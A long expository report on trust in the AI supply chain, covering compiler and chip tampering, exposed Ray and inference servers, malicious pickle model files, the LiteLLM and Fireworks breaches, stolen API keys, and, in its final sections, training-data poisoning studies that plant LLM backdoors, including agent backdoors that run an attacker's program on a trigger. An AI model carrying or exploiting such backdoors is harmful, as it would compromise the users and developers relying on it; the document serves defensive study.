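Requiring firmware with public source code doesn't fully settle these doubts, because computers run the output of a compiler, which may have been altered to add code that isn't in the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

Thompson's argument starts with a compiler that detects when it is compiling the Unix login program and secretly adds an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would find this trick, so he adds a second one, which detects when the compiler is compiling a new version of itself and inserts both tricks into the result. He compiles this version once, installs it, and then deletes both tricks from the source code. Anyone who later compiles the clean source with the installed compiler gets another compiler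 with both tricks, so the extra password survives even though it no longer appears in any source code.

Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that malicious code gets harder to detect at lower levels and would be nearly impossible to detect in microcode, the instructions inside a processor.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler proposed a partial solution for compilers, which is to compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler and then use the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. The test misses tampering only if the unrelated compiler has been tampered with in the same way, which is less likely the less history the two compilers share.

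Nobody can do the same with a chip. A laboratory can grind one down layer by layer and photograph its circuits, but this destroys the chip and doesn't show for certain what is in the next one off the production line. Public source code is still useful because outsiders can find accidental flaws in it. In *Lights Out*, todb (2026) announced critical flaws in OpenBMC's public code that let attackers bypass its login.

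### Counterfeit parts

Buyers have more reason to worry about fraud than about tricks as elaborate as Thompson's. Counterfeiters take chips from scrapped equipment, print new labels on them and sell them as new or as a better model. In 2012 a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeiting in the military's supply chain, involving more than a million parts. A worn-out chip can fail early or miscalculate, so a counterfeit can do harm even if nobody intended an attack.

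Counterfeits can also defeat secure boot. In 2020 the security company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco network switches. Their owner had discovered they were fake only when a software update stopped them from working. One contained an added circuit that exploited a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up program, so the switch ran software without a proper signature check. F-Secure found no back door (a hidden way in left on purpose). The counterfeiters seem to have wanted only to sell cheap switches at Cisco's prices, but they could have used the same bypass to load spyware.

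Evidence about AI servers specifically is weaker. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, lists counterfeit chips as one reason AI security has to cover more than software. Eclypsium says in its marketing that AI hardware sometimes arrives with tampered or counterfeit parts, but the company sells the checks that would find them.

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains that attestation depends on the vendor endorsing each device's identity before shipping it. A copy without a genuine key should therefore fail the check, but attestation cannot establish whether the vendor was honest.

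### Undoing restrictions in a chip

Manufacturers often sell one chip design as several products and use fuses to switch off parts of the cheaper ones. Nvidia used its GA100 chip in both the A100, a data-centre accelerator, and the CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card. The mining card had 8 gigabytes of usable memory, though its package held about 80.

In November 2026 a researcher called Kate published a way to undo this in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (2026). Kate used voltage fault injection, which disturbs a chip's power supply at a precise moment to make a circuit malfunction. This bypassed the lock on the chip's fuses, so Kate could blow the ones that would change its settings. 快科技's *NVIDIA显卡限制惨遭破解* (2026) reports that nine of ten cards gained the full 80 gigabytes and the tenth gained 64. The changes are permanent and can ruin a card, but the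 mining card costs about $3,000 second-hand, while some versions of the 80-gigabyte A100 sell for more than $20,000.

Kate also found that the modified cards were about 1.2 times as fast as an A100, but Amir (2026) notes in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* that this claim rests on a single benchmark. The modified cards have 120 to 126 working processing units, 11% to 17% more than the A100's 108, which could explain most of the difference in speed. The memory result has more support, because Krohn (2026) had already presented a different method in *FACEB13D exploit* that unlocked 64 gigabytes on the same card.

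These results refute the assumption that an owner can't change what the maker fixed in a chip's fuses, at least for this 2020 design. They do not show that anyone can forge a chip's identity, because Kate's modified cards still reported themselves as a generic "NVIDIA Graphics Device", which a buyer who had paid for an A100 could notice. Since the attack changes the hardware, it is mainly a threat from owners, dishonest sellers and people who handle chips in transit, the same people export controls are meant to restrain. Kate told Nvidia about the flaw before publishing.

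### Alleged back doors

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for tracking technology in exported chips but didn't publish evidence of a back door. Briefly's *Nvidia Says AI Chips Don't Have Kill Switch* reports Nvidia's answer that its chips contain no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

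Nvidia argued that such features would be bad engineering as well as bad policy, because attackers could find and use them too. Its main example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping copies of the keys. Researchers soon found flaws in it, and the government's access made people trust it less. The example supports Nvidia's claim that back doors are dangerous, but it does not show that the H20 lacks one.

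Outsiders can't verify the denial. The H20 is based on a chip design with about 80 billion transistors, and a hidden function might respond only to one secret input, which random testing would almost certainly miss. Even finding a hidden function wouldn't necessarily show that it was meant as a back door. The undocumented function that Nvidia's researchers found in AMI's firmware gave access to memory, much as a back door would, but it may be a debugging tool that somebody forgot to remove.

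Both sides also had motives for their claims. Nvidia would lose customers worldwide if it admitted to a back door, and China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. The risk of losing customers makes a deliberate back door less likely, but this won't do much to reassure a buyer who fears the US government more than Nvidia, since a government might compel a company to act against its own interests.

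### Checking where a chip is

The tracking technology that worried China's regulator would address chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* cites analysts' claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of banned chips have reached China. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Megaspeed Scandal and What It Means for Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that about 50,000 chips are unaccounted for at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that was one of Nvidia's largest buyers in the region.

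One proposed check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server at a known place sends a random number, and the chip signs it with its private key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is at most

200 × t / 2 = 100 × t

If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of location, because a busy network or the chip's owner could have delayed it, so the method can confirm that a chip is where it should be but not that it has been smuggled.

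The check also assumes that the private key never leaves the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to answer in the chip's place. This attack is hard to guard against because the smuggler owns the chip, can take years and is willing to destroy a few samples. Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation keys from ordinary server memory, so their method would not work on a GPU that keeps its key inside the chip. Kate showed that an owner can defeat other protections inside an Nvidia chip, but extracting a key is a different problem. Even so, proponents should not take tamper resistance for granted, because processor makers exclude many physical attacks from their security guarantees.

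An owner could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The check would then need to penalise disconnection, for example by withholding software updates or making the chip stop working without regular approval. Requiring regular approval creates a kind of kill switch, and anyone who stole the approval key or broke into the approval system might be able to shut down many data centres at once.

Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would require location checks on advanced chips for export and require exporters to report signs of diversion or tampering. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that uses message delays to estimate a chip's location. Because the software is optional, it helps honest companies find missing chips but doesn't stop smugglers from leaving it off.

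By November 2026 the debate in Washington had widened to whether Chinese companies should be allowed to rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia at all, according to 24/7 Wall St. Location checks cannot enforce a restriction on rentals, because a chip in Singapore that a company in China rents over the internet is still at its declared location. Enforcement would depend on cloud providers knowing who their customers are.

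## Whether AI software and downloaded model files can be trusted

A company with genuine chips and clean firmware still runs software and loads model files that other people made. Attackers have exploited two assumptions that companies usually make about them: that the programs that schedule work and serve models need no login because they sit on a private network, and that a model file is safe to open because it contains only numbers.

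### Ray and the missing login

Ray is an open-source program that spreads Python work over many machines, and AI developers use it for both training and serving. A user sends Ray a job, which is a command that Ray runs on its cluster of machines. In 2023 the security firm Bishop Fox told Anyscale, Ray's developer, that anyone who could reach the interface for submitting jobs over a network could use it without logging in. According to Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*, an intruder could take any data, scripts or files in the cluster. If the cluster ran on a rented cloud, the intruder could sometimes also get powerful credentials for the customer's cloud account.

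Anyscale denied that this was a vulnerability. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, is labeled "Disputed" and records the company's position that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. The argument has merit, because Ray exists to run whatever code its users submit, so inspecting the code could not distinguish an attack from an ordinary job. Anyscale therefore tells operators to provide security and isolation outside the cluster. But a login could at least distinguish users from strangers, and without one, a single wrong network setting gives a stranger control of the whole cluster.

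Because Anyscale treated the disputed behaviour as a feature, it never released a version that fixed it. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) point out in *ShadowRay 2.0* that security tools could detect the CVE, but operators had nothing to upgrade to.

Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which sells protection for software while it runs. In March 2024, Oligo disclosed that attackers had been exploiting the flaw since late 2023, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. They had broken into thousands of exposed Ray servers, where they mined cryptocurrency and stole passwords and data.

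In November 2025 Oligo found a new group doing the same thing on a larger scale. The group sent out jobs that made Ray servers across the internet contact the attackers. This revealed which servers would run their commands. The attackers then used Ray's own scheduling to start their program on every machine in a cluster. They usually took only about 60% of the processing power to make the owner less likely to notice. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the attackers' program occupied 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory. Rival gangs were breaking into the same machines and shutting down each other's mining programs. On 5 November GitLab removed the account that distributed the group's software, but the group was back on GitHub by 10 November.

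Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers only used Ray's features as designed. That supports Anyscale's description of the software, but the attacks also show that many operators never built the controlled network that Anyscale's threat model requires. Since version 2.52.0, operators can make Ray require a token, a kind of password for programs. Those who don't still depend entirely on the network for protection.

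### A flaw that spread by copying

Anyscale made its decision deliberately, but several makers of inference servers ended up relying on a private network because they copied code from one another. Inference servers divide their work among several processes, and many use a library called ZeroMQ to pass messages between them. A convenient function in its Python version rebuilds Python objects from incoming messages using pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle data can include instructions to run code, so if a server accepts these messages from anyone, any sender can run commands on it.

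Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces this pattern through six projects. Oligo found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in other servers, sometimes in code that matched line for line. The vulnerable file in the inference server SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". Modular's Max Server borrowed code from both vLLM and SGLang.

| Software | What its developers did | When |
|---|---|---|
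| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data | October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a secret-key check on each message | May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data-only format | June 2025 |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes | Still incomplete when Oligo published |
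| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | Nothing | Still vulnerable when Oligo published |

These fixes vary in strength. Meta and Modular entirely removed the ability to send code. Nvidia's check works like a checksum that only someone with the secret key can compute, so it keeps outsiders out. But an intruder who takes over one process and finds the key could presumably still attack the others. vLLM's fix protects users of the default engine but may not protect anyone who went back to the old one.

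The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports that the Python library that provides the convenient function has also addressed the problem. But in 2026 the security blog CypherByte described another critical flaw in SGLang, CVE-2026-3059, in which a different part of the program also used ZeroMQ and pickle without requiring a login. The blog reported that no confirmed attacks were known.

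### Exposed servers and the time to the first attack

Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Its figures for Ray are much higher but less certain. Lumelsky and Elbaz give the number of exposed servers as more than 230,000 in one place and over 200,000 in another. They call this a tenfold increase, but they also say that only a few thousand were visible in 2024, which would make the increase much larger. Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The count is good evidence that exposure is common, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many real servers are exposed.

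Other scans also show that this exposure is common. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 internet-facing computers running Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so many of the owners, or whoever packaged the software for them, must have changed that setting. A safe default no longer protects a computer once someone changes it to reach the model from another device.

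Attackers now find such machines quickly. In March 2026 the security company Sysdig saw attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, about 20 hours after the disclosure of a serious flaw. Suppose an operator installs updates once a week and a flaw becomes public at a random moment in that week. The chance that the next update comes within 20 hours is

20 / 168 ≈ 12%

So if the operator follows a weekly schedule, attackers that fast would act first about seven times out of eight. Keeping the server off the internet gives the operator more time, as long as nobody hostile is already inside the network.

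### How a model file can run code

Developers who download a finished model get a file of weights. For years, most files for PyTorch used the pickle format. A pickle file is a short program for a simple virtual machine inside Python. Some of its instructions put numbers or text into a list, and others find a Python function by name and call it with given values. For example, a file can store one third as instructions to find Python's fraction function and call it with 1 and 3.

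This makes pickle very flexible, since it can rebuild almost any object. But the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call, so a file can call one that runs commands on the computer. Python will run those commands while loading the file, before anyone has used the model. The weights can still be good, so the developer may notice nothing.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, takes these instructions away. The file starts with a number that gives the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number format, dimensions, and start and end positions. Everything after the header is raw numbers. The loading program can check the header with simple arithmetic. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights at two bytes each must take up

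4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes

and the loader can reject a file whose positions don't match. The loader could still have bugs of its own, but an audit by Trail of Bits in 2023 found none that let a file run code.

The safetensors format only covers a model's weights. Many models also come with their own Python files, which some tools will run if the user agrees, and the format doesn't make those files safe. Converting old models to safetensors can also be risky, because a program has to load the pickle file first. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious file could take over Hugging Face's conversion service this way. An attacker could then have used the service's identity to propose changes to other people's models.

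### Why restricted loading failed

PyTorch's developers kept pickle and tried to make it safe with a "weights only" mode, in which the loader lets a file call only functions on an approved list. They recommended this mode for files from untrusted sources. In April 2025 they disclosed that Ji'an Zhou had found a way to run code despite the restriction in every version up to 2.5.1 (CVE-2025-32434).

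The vulnerability apparently came from the way PyTorch handled different file types, not from the approved list. Its loading function also accepted TorchScript files, which contain a program as well as weights, and passed them to a separate reader. The restriction applied only to the pickle reader. Version 2.6, which refuses TorchScript files in restricted mode, came out almost three months before the disclosure, so people who had kept PyTorch up to date were already safe. People who had followed the advice to use restricted mode were still vulnerable if they had an older version. Safetensors is the stronger defence because its loader doesn't call functions named in the file, so it doesn't need an approved list.

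### What scanning and signing establish

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and warns users about suspicious ones. By April 2025 its partner Protect AI had scanned about 1.4 million collections of model files and flagged around 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. Some of the flagged models may be harmless, since legitimate files also call unusual functions.

Scanners also miss some malicious files, so a clean scan, like a clean configuration audit, is evidence only that a file doesn't use known tricks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the scanner had not flagged. Their pickle files were deliberately broken partway through. The scanner failed on the broken files, but Python carries out pickle instructions as it reads them, so the malicious code near the beginning ran before the loader reached the error. Hugging Face removed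 the models, and the scanner's developers fixed the gap.

With the model-signing tool that the Open Source Security Foundation released in 2025, a publisher computes a hash of every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. A user can then recompute the hashes to confirm that the files are the ones the publisher signed, which is useful when the site hosting them is not fully trustworthy. When OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they gained access to several of its services' credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with public models. But an intruder who could replace a file on such a site might also replace the hash displayed next to it. Forging the signature would require the publisher's private key, which should be stored elsewhere.

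A valid signature on model files, like one on firmware, shows only who approved the files, not that the model behaves well. A model that learned hidden behaviour from planted training data would pass every hash check.

### The LiteLLM compromises

In 2026, attackers did a lot of damage with a publisher's genuine credentials. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Operators usually give it their access keys for all of those companies, which makes it a valuable target.

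The attack on LiteLLM began in March 2026, when a group known as TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in the automated system that builds their releases, where it had access to the system's secrets. The attackers obtained the token that allows LiteLLM's developers to publish on PyPI, the public collection from which most people install Python software.

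On 24 March the attackers used the token to publish LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The malicious code was in the packages on PyPI but not in LiteLLM's public source code, so reading the source would not have revealed it. In 1.82.7 it ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the code ran even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. The malicious code collected cloud credentials, login keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers.

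Because of a mistake by the attackers, the code kept starting new copies of itself until a computer at the company FutureSearch ran out of memory. An engineer there investigated and discovered the attack. He had LiteLLM only because another tool on his computer depended on it and had automatically downloaded the newest version. PyPI blocked the packages within hours, but by then people and automated systems had downloaded them tens of thousands of times. The AI training-data company Mercor later confirmed that the attack had affected it.

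A signature made with the stolen credentials would have been valid, so checking the publisher's identity would not have helped. Specifying an exact version to install would have helped. LiteLLM's developers said that users of their official container image were unaffected because it specified exact versions of the software it included. However, users who do this must also remember to install security updates.

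In April, LiteLLM had a problem unrelated to the stolen publishing token. An ordinary programming error in how its gateway checked access keys let someone without a login send commands to the database where it stores credentials (CVE-2026-42208). Attackers began exploiting the error within about two days of the advisory. On 30 November, Nanos and colleagues listed a LiteLLM supply chain attack among the events of the previous few weeks. Since they place that attack eight months after March, the versions and victims from March should not be attributed to it.

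### Breaches at inference providers

Many companies send data to an inference provider, which runs models for them on its own or rented GPUs and charges for each use. In November 2026, several customers of Fireworks AI announced that intruders had accessed their data through the provider.

Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the companies' statements. Fireworks first said that the intruder had reached secrets that a limited number of customers had stored for testing models, and that it had no evidence of access to models, datasets or live traffic. On 9 November it reported that the intruder had also obtained account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also described another break-in, on 24 October, in which the attacker used a security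 failure at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines to reach those machines and run a program.

The customers' statements show what their provider held, or could reach:

| Customer | What the intruder used or found | What was lost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Valid credentials for a storage area that Uber had built for the provider | Drivers' licence data | Nearly 7,900 people in state filings by mid-November |
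| Cursor, a maker of programming tools | A key that Cursor had given Fireworks | Records of coding sessions, some with passwords or keys in them | Fewer than 0.05% of users who had not turned on Privacy Mode |
| Notion, a maker of workplace software | Data that Notion had sent for analysis | Transcripts of conversations with its AI assistant | Under 1% of workspaces |

The Uber figure in *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026) covers only filings made before publication, so the final total may be higher. David notes that Uber's alerts never went off, probably because the intruder's credentials were valid, and that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three cases.

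Fireworks' assurances and Notion's disclosure can both be true, though they seem to conflict. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the 9 November notice, reports that Fireworks had no evidence that prompts or answers passing through its inference service had leaked. On the same day, Notion told customers that their conversations had leaked. Notion had sent the transcripts to Fireworks to be sorted into categories for a feature that reports how customers use AI, so the intruder could have taken them as a stored dataset without touching live traffic.

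Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) also shows how much an early notice can understate a breach. On 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to be artificial test data. Four days later it warned that customers' data might also be involved, and Notion received the final dataset on 8 November. Notion says most of the transcripts were not labelled with their authors, though the contents of a conversation can identify who wrote it.

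The breach went furthest at Cursor. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the stolen key opened a storage area for coding records, mostly from 2025, that the company was allowed to use for training. The intruder could only read the records, but a few still contained credentials, which let the intruder into business software that Cursor used, where there were more credentials. On 29 October, the intruder used one of these to place altered copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the storage from which Cursor delivers extensions to its users.

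The copies stayed there for about 11 hours, and Cursor says at most 5,000 users could have received one. The original source of the extension was never infected. If users' computers had required a valid signature from Anthropic, they could have rejected the copies, because the intruder had Cursor's credentials but not Anthropic's signing key.

Customers also have no way to test a promise of "zero data retention", under which a provider agrees not to keep prompts after answering them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three inference providers. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, dropped all three and stopped listing 125 endpoints (connections to particular models) as eligible for zero data retention. Nanos and colleagues instead describe the problem as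 providers not honouring the promise. Both accounts can be true. A provider that keeps prompts has more for attackers to steal, but an intruder can also copy prompts as they arrive, even if the provider deletes them a moment later. OpenRouter's change to its listings is not evidence that all 125 endpoints leaked prompts.

### Stolen access to models

Fireworks attributes its breaches to a criminal group that steals access to AI models and resells it, a practice called LLMjacking. The thief needs only an API key, the string of characters that identifies a paying customer's program. The model's owner then bills that customer for whatever the thief's buyers use.

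Google published the most widely quoted figures on 2 November. According to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026), Google's report found fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. These are the worst cases among incidents that Google's investigators saw, so they don't measure the average loss or how many companies are affected. Customers with small losses are also unlikely to hire investigators.

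The figure of $100,000 a day shows why thieves want keys. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the price of renting one A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour, so $100,000 would rent more than 1,000 of them for a day. A thief who breaks into a Ray cluster gets only the chips in that cluster, while one who steals a key can use the model company's chips up to the customer's spending limit.

According to Google, the thieves usually got in through exposed or stolen cloud credentials. One group, for example, used a badly configured key for an automated account. It also ran a fake web page that persuaded people to paste in the data that kept them logged in to a model service. With that data, the group could get in without a password or a second login step.

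Companies that connect other companies' software to AI models are good targets for attackers seeking API keys. In May 2026 Braintrust, which helps developers monitor AI applications, found an intruder in one of its cloud accounts. Paganini (2026), in *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks*, reports that the company told customers to replace the keys they used to reach AI models. Arghire (2026), in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*, reports that those three companies had also disclosed breaches by early November. Nanos and colleagues add that Railway and OpenCode lost users' API keys.

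A customer can set a spending limit, which caps the loss from a stolen key but may also interrupt a legitimate service on a busy day. It can also restrict which networks a key works from. After its breach, Cursor tightened these restrictions across its suppliers where it could. This would stop a thief who copied a key and tried it from another network, but not one who was already running programs on the supplier's own machines, as the attacker at Fireworks was on 24 October.

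## Whether training data is free of planted material

An attacker can compromise a model by planting text in its training data, even if the model file contains no malicious code and nobody has altered the weights since training. Researchers call this data poisoning, and they worry most about backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input, and then it does what the attacker chose. Developers can't read all their training data, so they assume that filtering removes planted material or that its share of the data is too small to matter.

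### From web page to training run

Training data for language models mostly starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links across the web and saves the pages it finds. Many developers download crawled pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

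The developer's software extracts plain text from each page. Filters then discard pages in the wrong language, pages with suspicious features such as heavy repetition, and pages that a small model rates as poor. Deduplication removes copies. The developer mixes the remaining text with other sources, such as code and encyclopedias, and trains the model on the mixture in a stage called pretraining. Post-training on smaller, more carefully chosen data then turns the model into an assistant.

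Outsiders have the most influence over training data at the start of the pipeline. Before the crawl, anyone can publish a page, comment on someone else's or edit Wikipedia. If a dataset is only a list of web addresses, whoever controls an address at download time decides what the developer receives. The developer controls the filtering, deduplication and mixing, but the filters for open datasets are public, so an attacker can test a text against them before planting it. Post-training data is harder to reach, though an attacker might join the contractors or volunteers who write it.

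### Expired addresses and scheduled snapshots

Most early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could alter the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this in practice and found two ways.

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. When a website's domain name lapses, anybody can buy it and put a different image at the old address, under the old caption. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or another dataset, COYO-700M.

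An attacker may need less than that. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified the image they had chosen. They also bought a few expired domains from each dataset they studied and logged the requests. They served no images, but over six months they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

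Attackers can also plant material through Wikipedia. Developers train on its snapshots, which English Wikipedia makes twice a month by copying the articles in a fixed order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. Editors often undo malicious edits within minutes, but one made just before the article is copied stays in the snapshot.

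The researchers used records of past edits to estimate that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way. For other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%. They changed nothing on Wikipedia itself. Their estimate ignores the site's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusive IP addresses, so a real attacker would probably reach far fewer articles.

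### Checking downloads against a hash

A stored hash blocks the attack through expired domains. The dataset's maker lists a hash of each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, someone who buys the domain has no practical way to find a different image with the same hash.

Checking images against their original hashes also rejects images that websites changed for innocent reasons, such as resizing. Carlini and colleagues checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. About 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash, so strict checking would discard about 62% of the surviving images. Looser hashes that ignore small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

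After the researchers contacted the datasets' makers, six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged, but the option is off by default. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order, or waiting a day before releasing each snapshot so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

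Hashes can't detect planted material that was already on a page when the hashes were recorded. They also can't protect a fresh crawl of the web, because there is no earlier trusted copy to compare it with.

### A fixed share or a fixed count

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, and 0.1% was a typical figure. Larger models train on more data, so they seemed harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data.

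The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set at random positions and did every run three times, for 72 models in all. Each planted document consisted of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. The intended backdoor was a harmless one that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

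The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, their share of the training data is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

| Model's weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
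| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to poison the largest model. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, it would take about 155,000 documents of this length.

Several controls support the result. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. Halving or doubling the clean data for the smaller models made little difference. In a separate test, the researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had seen. Packing many planted examples into one training step made each one less effective. Phrases that resembled the trigger seldom produced the planted behavior, especially after further training on clean data.

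The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the attack aimed to produce harmful behavior. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many planted examples the attack needed.

A likely explanation is that almost nothing in the clean data mentions the trigger, so more clean data does little to contradict what the planted documents teach. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything doesn't have this advantage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data at random and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed

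rise ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. For general damage, then, the share does matter, and the old belief is wrong only about backdoors.

### From gibberish to harmful commands

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy, such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether harder behaviours need more documents.

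In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. One trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a company's name, which could appear on that company's computers without the attacker putting it there.

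The researchers gave each model 32 tries at every test prompt and counted a success if any try produced the harmful command. These are the results with 0.1% of the training data poisoned:

| Model's weights | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models trained without the poison never produced the command. The poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

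Counting the best of 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a 92.7% success rate over 32 tries would mean about 8% per try, which is still serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

The attack also needed far more material than the gibberish backdoor. At 0.1%, Hu and colleagues planted about 500,000 documents. When they cut this to 2,500, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the rare string fell to 1.4%, in a single training run. They did not report results for the file-path trigger at that level. Harmful commands therefore seem possible to plant, but much harder than gibberish. Because every model trained on the same amount of data, the experiment can't show whether success depends on the number of planted documents or their share of the training data.

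### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues didn't put their main models through realistic post-training. In a smaller test, they took a model backdoored to switch to German and trained it to answer German questions in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this training corrected the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, and a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't target it so precisely.

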